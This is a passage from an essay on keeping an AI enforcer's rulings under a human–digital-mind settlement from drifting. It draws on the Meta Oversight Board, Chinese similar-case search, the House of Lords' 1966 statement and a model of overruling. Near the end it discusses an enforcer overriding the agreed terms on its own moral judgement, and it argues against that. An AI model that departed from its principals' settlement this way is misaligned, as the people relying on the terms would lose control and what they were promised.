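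The Oversight Board's own account, *From Bold Experiment to Essential Institution*, is much more favourable. It emphasises the Board's recommendations, more than 300 in all, of which Meta has implemented 75 per cent. One led Meta to allow a Persian protest slogan that can mean either "death to Khamenei" or "down with Khamenei", after which Instagram posts containing it rose by 29 per cent across the same pages, groups and accounts. After Meta relaxed its treatment of the Arabic word *shaheed*, loosely "martyr", the number of daily posts that contained the word and had more than 50,000 views rose by 19.5 per cent.

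These figures suggest that general advice reached much further than individual rulings. But they are the Board's own before-and-after comparisons, and news events could also change how often people use such words. The 75 per cent figure gives a small change to a notice the same weight as a change to a major policy. Meta's *H2 2025 Report on the Oversight Board* (Turner, 2026) calls the Board an industry-leading model, but the Board admits that it never gets as much access or influence as it would like.

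The Oversight Board's funding is a partial model for an enforcer's auditors. The money sits in an irrevocable trust, members serve fixed terms, and Meta can't take back committed money over a decision it dislikes. CNA's *Meta commits $13 million in additional funding for oversight board until 2028* reports that the Board sharply criticised Meta in 2025 for "hastily" dismantling its American fact-checking programme, and that Meta later gave it more money. So far the Board has been able to criticise the company that funds it. But it still depends on Meta for its next commitment, whereas a settlement could set aside money for its auditors permanently.

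The caseload is a harder problem. If an enforcer issued forty million rulings a year, a similar body hearing fifty cases a year would see one in 800,000 of them, so it would have to spend its time on rulings that bind many others. One of the Board's cases shows how to find them. Meta keeps a bank of images that its systems remove automatically wherever they reappear, and a reviewer had wrongly added a cartoon about police violence in Colombia. The Oversight Board reports that, at its urging, Meta began to watch for sudden rises in non-violating content matched by the bank. An enforcer's auditors could similarly watch for precedents whose applications claimants often challenge successfully.

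### Matching recent judgments in China

China's courts try to align judgments while judges are still writing them. In guidance issued in July 2020, the Supreme People's Court told judges to search for similar past cases in several situations, including when a dispute has no settled rule. If a party cites one of the court's official guiding cases, the judge must say in the reasons whether the judgment follows it. Among other cases, judges should look first at those from the previous three years. Some local courts also have software that compares a draft judgment with similar ones and warns when the outcome looks unusual.

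This could catch a careless or biased judge. But a preference for recent cases would worsen slow drift, because the standard for comparison would keep moving. After twenty grants to minds with longer and longer pauses, the software would accept a twenty-first without warning, but would issue a warning if a panel applied the founding standard and refused. The guiding cases could serve as a fixed standard, but the guidance allows newer ones to replace them. A settlement that copied the system should search the founding examples first and never let later rulings displace them.

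### Undoing a seven-year limit

Suppose the enforcer has extended the accepted pause once a year, and in year 20 the auditors report that it has grown from 30 days to seven years. The founding examples granted a share after a pause of 30 days and refused one after two years. The enforcer did not follow the refusal because later claimants had backups.

The enforcer could quickly overrule its own line of cases, but it would have to choose a new limit, and its idea of a reasonable pause may be what drifted. If it now thinks three years is modest, it will set a three-year limit and consider the drift corrected. Another body should therefore choose the limit, or at least approve it.

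Returning to the founding examples would remove the later rulings on pauses and have a panel decide again from the text and the examples. This restores something the parties agreed on, but it doesn't supply a limit, because every figure between 30 days and two years fits both examples. It would also discard useful rulings, such as one on how to count the days when a mind runs for an hour during a pause. The panel could keep such rulings if they gave the same result under the founding limit.

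Whether expiry dates correct drift depends on what expires. If each ruling lapsed after ten years, the earliest and strictest ones would go first. In year 20, the rulings still in force would be those that had accepted pauses of between 349 days and seven years, and the 30-day ruling would have been gone for a decade. It would be better for all the rulings to expire together, leaving only the founding examples. If that happened every five years and the limit went back to 30 days each time, it would never go much above 90 days. However, a model that had itself drifted wouldn't return the limit to 30 days, and a mind planning a long pause couldn't know which limit would apply when it resumed.

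The enforcer could also refer the question to representatives of humans and digital minds, who can choose any limit and trade it against something else. But the side that benefits from the limit in force during negotiations can keep it by refusing every offer. That side is digital minds if the limit stays at seven years, and humans if it falls back to 30 days. To prevent this, the settlement could put disputed shares into a reserve fund until the parties agree, so that neither side gains by waiting.

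In open ratification, the parties approve the seven-year limit as a deliberate change. They may well want to, because storage may have become so reliable that a seven-year pause now carries less risk than a 30-day one did at the founding, and thousands of minds may have organised their lives around the longer limit. Ratification makes the change explicit, but it rewards the side that gained from drift if the other side agrees only because the change has become too hard to undo. The auditors should therefore report early, while a return to the old limit is still realistic.

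The parties would do best to combine several of these options for this limit. An alarm would stop further extensions, and the representatives would then negotiate for a fixed period. If they failed to agree, a panel from both sides would choose a limit within the range that the founding examples leave open.

### What paused minds are owed

Suppose a mind stops early in year 20, just after the limit has reached seven years, and will resume six years later. It checked the rulings beforehand and expects to receive six shares when it resumes, which it will need in order to pay for storage. In year 21, a panel cuts the limit to one year. A human who relied on the old rule could hear the news and change plans, but the stopped mind can't object, resume early or learn of the change.

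The fairest rule is probably to apply the new limit only to pauses that begin after the auditors publish their warning. Minds that stopped earlier would keep the seven-year limit for that pause, so the old rule would no longer apply to any of them by year 27. If 50,000 minds were affected and each had three more shares to collect, they would collect 150,000 shares during the transition. Other people would have to give up those shares, although they never agreed to the longer limit. Setting the cut-off at the warning rather than the final decision would prevent owners from rushing to stop thousands of minds under the old rule while the panel deliberated.

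An owner who stored a million minds purely to collect their shares took a risk on a doubtful reading and deserves less protection for relying on it. But the minds may not have chosen this scheme, and some may depend on the money. The panel could pay their storage costs directly and refuse the owner any surplus. It should not take back shares that minds have already received and spent in good faith.

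When the drift is towards refusal, some claimants will have received too little. The enforcer can pay arrears to a claimant who still exists, but if a stopped mind lost its share, couldn't pay for storage and was deleted, no later correction will help it. This is a reason to keep minds whose claims are in dispute in storage until the appeal or audit is finished, even if they can't pay.

### How the House of Lords released itself

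In 1898, in *London Tramways v. London County Council*, the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, confirmed that it had to follow its own past decisions and that only Parliament could correct a wrong one. On 26 July 1966 the Lord Chancellor, Lord Gardiner, read out a Practice Statement on behalf of the judges. They warned that following precedent too rigidly could cause injustice and hold back the law's development. They would still treat earlier decisions as normally binding, but would depart from one "when it appears right to do so".

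The statement also told the judges to remember the danger of upsetting existing contracts, property and tax arrangements, and the special need for certainty in criminal law. They used the power cautiously at first. In a 1972 case about industrial injury benefits, most of the seven judges thought a 1967 decision was wrong, but the House left it in place. Lord Reid said that they should only rarely reopen questions about what a statute means. In *R v. Shivpuri* (1986), however, the House overruled a decision on criminal attempts that it had made only a year earlier, and Lord Bridge said that when an error is serious, "the sooner it is corrected the better".

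Both cases concerned the wording of statutes, so they are relevant to a settlement. An early correction disturbs fewer plans, which favours the approach in *Shivpuri*. Lord Reid's caution makes more sense where a legislature can amend the text to fix a mistake that judges leave alone. A settlement whose text never changes has no such legislature, so any mistake the enforcer declined to correct would remain.

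The House freed itself from its precedents by announcing a change in practice, without a new statute or a dispute to decide. It could do this because the precedents' binding force had rested largely on its own practice. This should also worry designers, because an enforcer bound only by its own habit of following past rulings can release itself in the same way. The settlement should therefore contain the duty to follow precedent, and a separate program should apply it.

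### Why overruling can keep the law unstable

A power to overrule would be less worrying if errors tended to disappear over time. Gennaioli and Shleifer (2007), in *Overruling and the Instability of Law*, built a model in which they don't. It uses the same dog bites and threshold of aggressiveness as their model of distinguishing, but a later judge can now throw out the old threshold and set a new one, at a personal cost *k* for the extra work and the risk of criticism. A judge who prefers the threshold *A*ⱼ overrules an existing threshold *A*ᵢ if

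(*A*ᵢ − *A*ⱼ)² ≥ 2*k*

so judges overrule the rules they dislike most. Suppose that a third of judges favour victims and prefer a threshold of 0.2, a third are unbiased and prefer 0.5, and a third favour owners and prefer 0.8.

| Cost of overruling, *k* | What happens to the rule |
|---|---|
| Above 0.18 | The first judge's rule lasts forever |
| Between 0.045 and 0.18 | The two biased groups keep overruling each other, but an unbiased first rule lasts |
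| Below 0.045 | All three groups overrule each other |

If both kinds of error are equally bad, the unbiased rule gets 25 per cent of cases wrong and each biased rule gets 34 per cent wrong. The average is 31 per cent in every row of the table. Making rules easier to overrule doesn't improve the law on average, because a biased judge is as likely to undo a correction as an unbiased judge is to make one.

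Lawsuits don't push the rule towards the better threshold either. In the model, people know whom the appeal court favours, and they appeal when it favours them. If trials are cheap enough compared with the sum at stake, somebody eventually wins, and the rule changes as often as if nothing discouraged judges from overruling. Gennaioli and Shleifer cite research showing that the US Supreme Court overrules precedents that don't suit its political orientation. This fits their model, but it would also fit any theory in which judges follow their own preferences.

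A correcting panel might produce these swings if its majority alternated between humans who wanted a 90-day limit and digital minds who wanted seven years, because each new majority could overrule the last. Organisations on both sides would hold back their test claims until the panel suited them, and a mind that stopped under one limit could resume under the other. A lone enforcer with steady preferences wouldn't produce these swings, since it has no reason to overrule a rule it likes.

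The one encouraging exception in the model is that the law settles on the efficient rule if unbiased judges find overruling easier than biased ones do and the biased judges aren't too extreme. With the thresholds above, suppose the difficulty of overruling is 0.04 for an unbiased judge and 0.06 for a biased one. The unbiased judge will replace either biased rule, but no biased judge will replace the unbiased one. Designers can't reliably pick out unbiased judges, but they may come close by making correction easy for a panel on which both sides agree and hard for a majority from one side. If the two sides moved far enough apart, even the greater difficulty wouldn't stop a one-sided majority.

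### A power to correct is also a power to revise

Any settlement meant to be permanent faces a dilemma. Whoever has the power to declare that a line of rulings has drifted, and to replace it, can also change what people are owed and call the change a correction. A hostile panel could take away an entitlement that the founders intended digital minds to have by describing it as drift. But if nobody has that power, the enforcer's early mistakes become permanent, along with any drift already in its precedents.

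One way to narrow the panel's power is to allow corrections only towards the founding record. The panel could replace the seven-year limit with six months or a year, but not with ten years. Before a correction took effect, a program would run the anchor cases under it and reject it if the outcomes were further from the founding ones than before. The panel would still use judgement within that range and could favour one side, but it could no longer present a change that the founders had ruled out as a correction.

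That restriction does not help with mistakes made at the start. Suppose no founding example covered copies, and the founding enforcer misread a clause and refused every claim by a copy. Auditors would compare later rulings with a record that included those refusals, so they would find no drift even after forty years of the same mistake. The program would also reject any attempt to correct it.

The parties could make corrections easier in the early years. For the first decade, say, a simple majority that included members from both sides could overrule any ruling, and after that a correction would need a majority of each side. Early on, few people have relied on the rulings, and the negotiators are still there to explain what they meant. But slow drift may not be visible by the end of that decade. In the pause cases, after ten years the limit would be only about nine months, still well within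 the range that the founding examples allow.

Letting anyone check every correction seems more useful than adding a second panel to watch the first, because somebody would then have to watch the second. The public record would contain the old rule, the new one, the anchor results under each and the votes of both sides. A determined majority could still abuse its power, but the losing side could use the record to prove it.

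### When drift may be moral progress

Some people would object to treating drift as something to correct. Founders can be wrong about who matters, and judges sometimes notice before the parties do. If the founders had wrongly denied copies any share and the enforcer had gradually begun to grant one, undoing that to stay faithful to the original rules could restore a serious injustice. Darmon and Reed also argue, on practical grounds, that gradual change through rulings relieves pressure and is more stable in the long term than periodic rewriting from above.

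But such a change needs consent. Each side gave something up for the terms it received, and an enforcer that improves the terms on its own authority takes from one side what it was promised. The enforcer may also be mistaken. An AI system whose values had gone wrong would be just as confident that it was making progress as one with good values, and its reasons might be just as persuasive. If the enforcer may depart from the settlement whenever it thinks the result would be better, humans and digital minds are relying on its moral judgement, which the fixed settlement was supposed to make unnecessary.

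This reply is strong for entitlements that two represented parties traded with each other, such as the length of a paid pause. It is much weaker for beings who were not party to the bargain. The excluded copies never agreed to get nothing, and the parties who would have to agree to include them would lose by it. Requiring the existing parties' agreement lets them keep the copies excluded for as long as it suits them.

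A settlement could deal with some of this by requiring the enforcer to report its conclusions while leaving the decision to the parties. If it concluded that copies have experiences, it would publish the evidence and put the question to the parties by a fixed date. Until then it would hold the copies' disputed shares in reserve and forbid their deletion. The copies would have their own representatives in the negotiation, even before anyone had decided that they were owed anything. If the parties still refused, the copies would not receive their shares, even if the enforcer was right that they have experiences.
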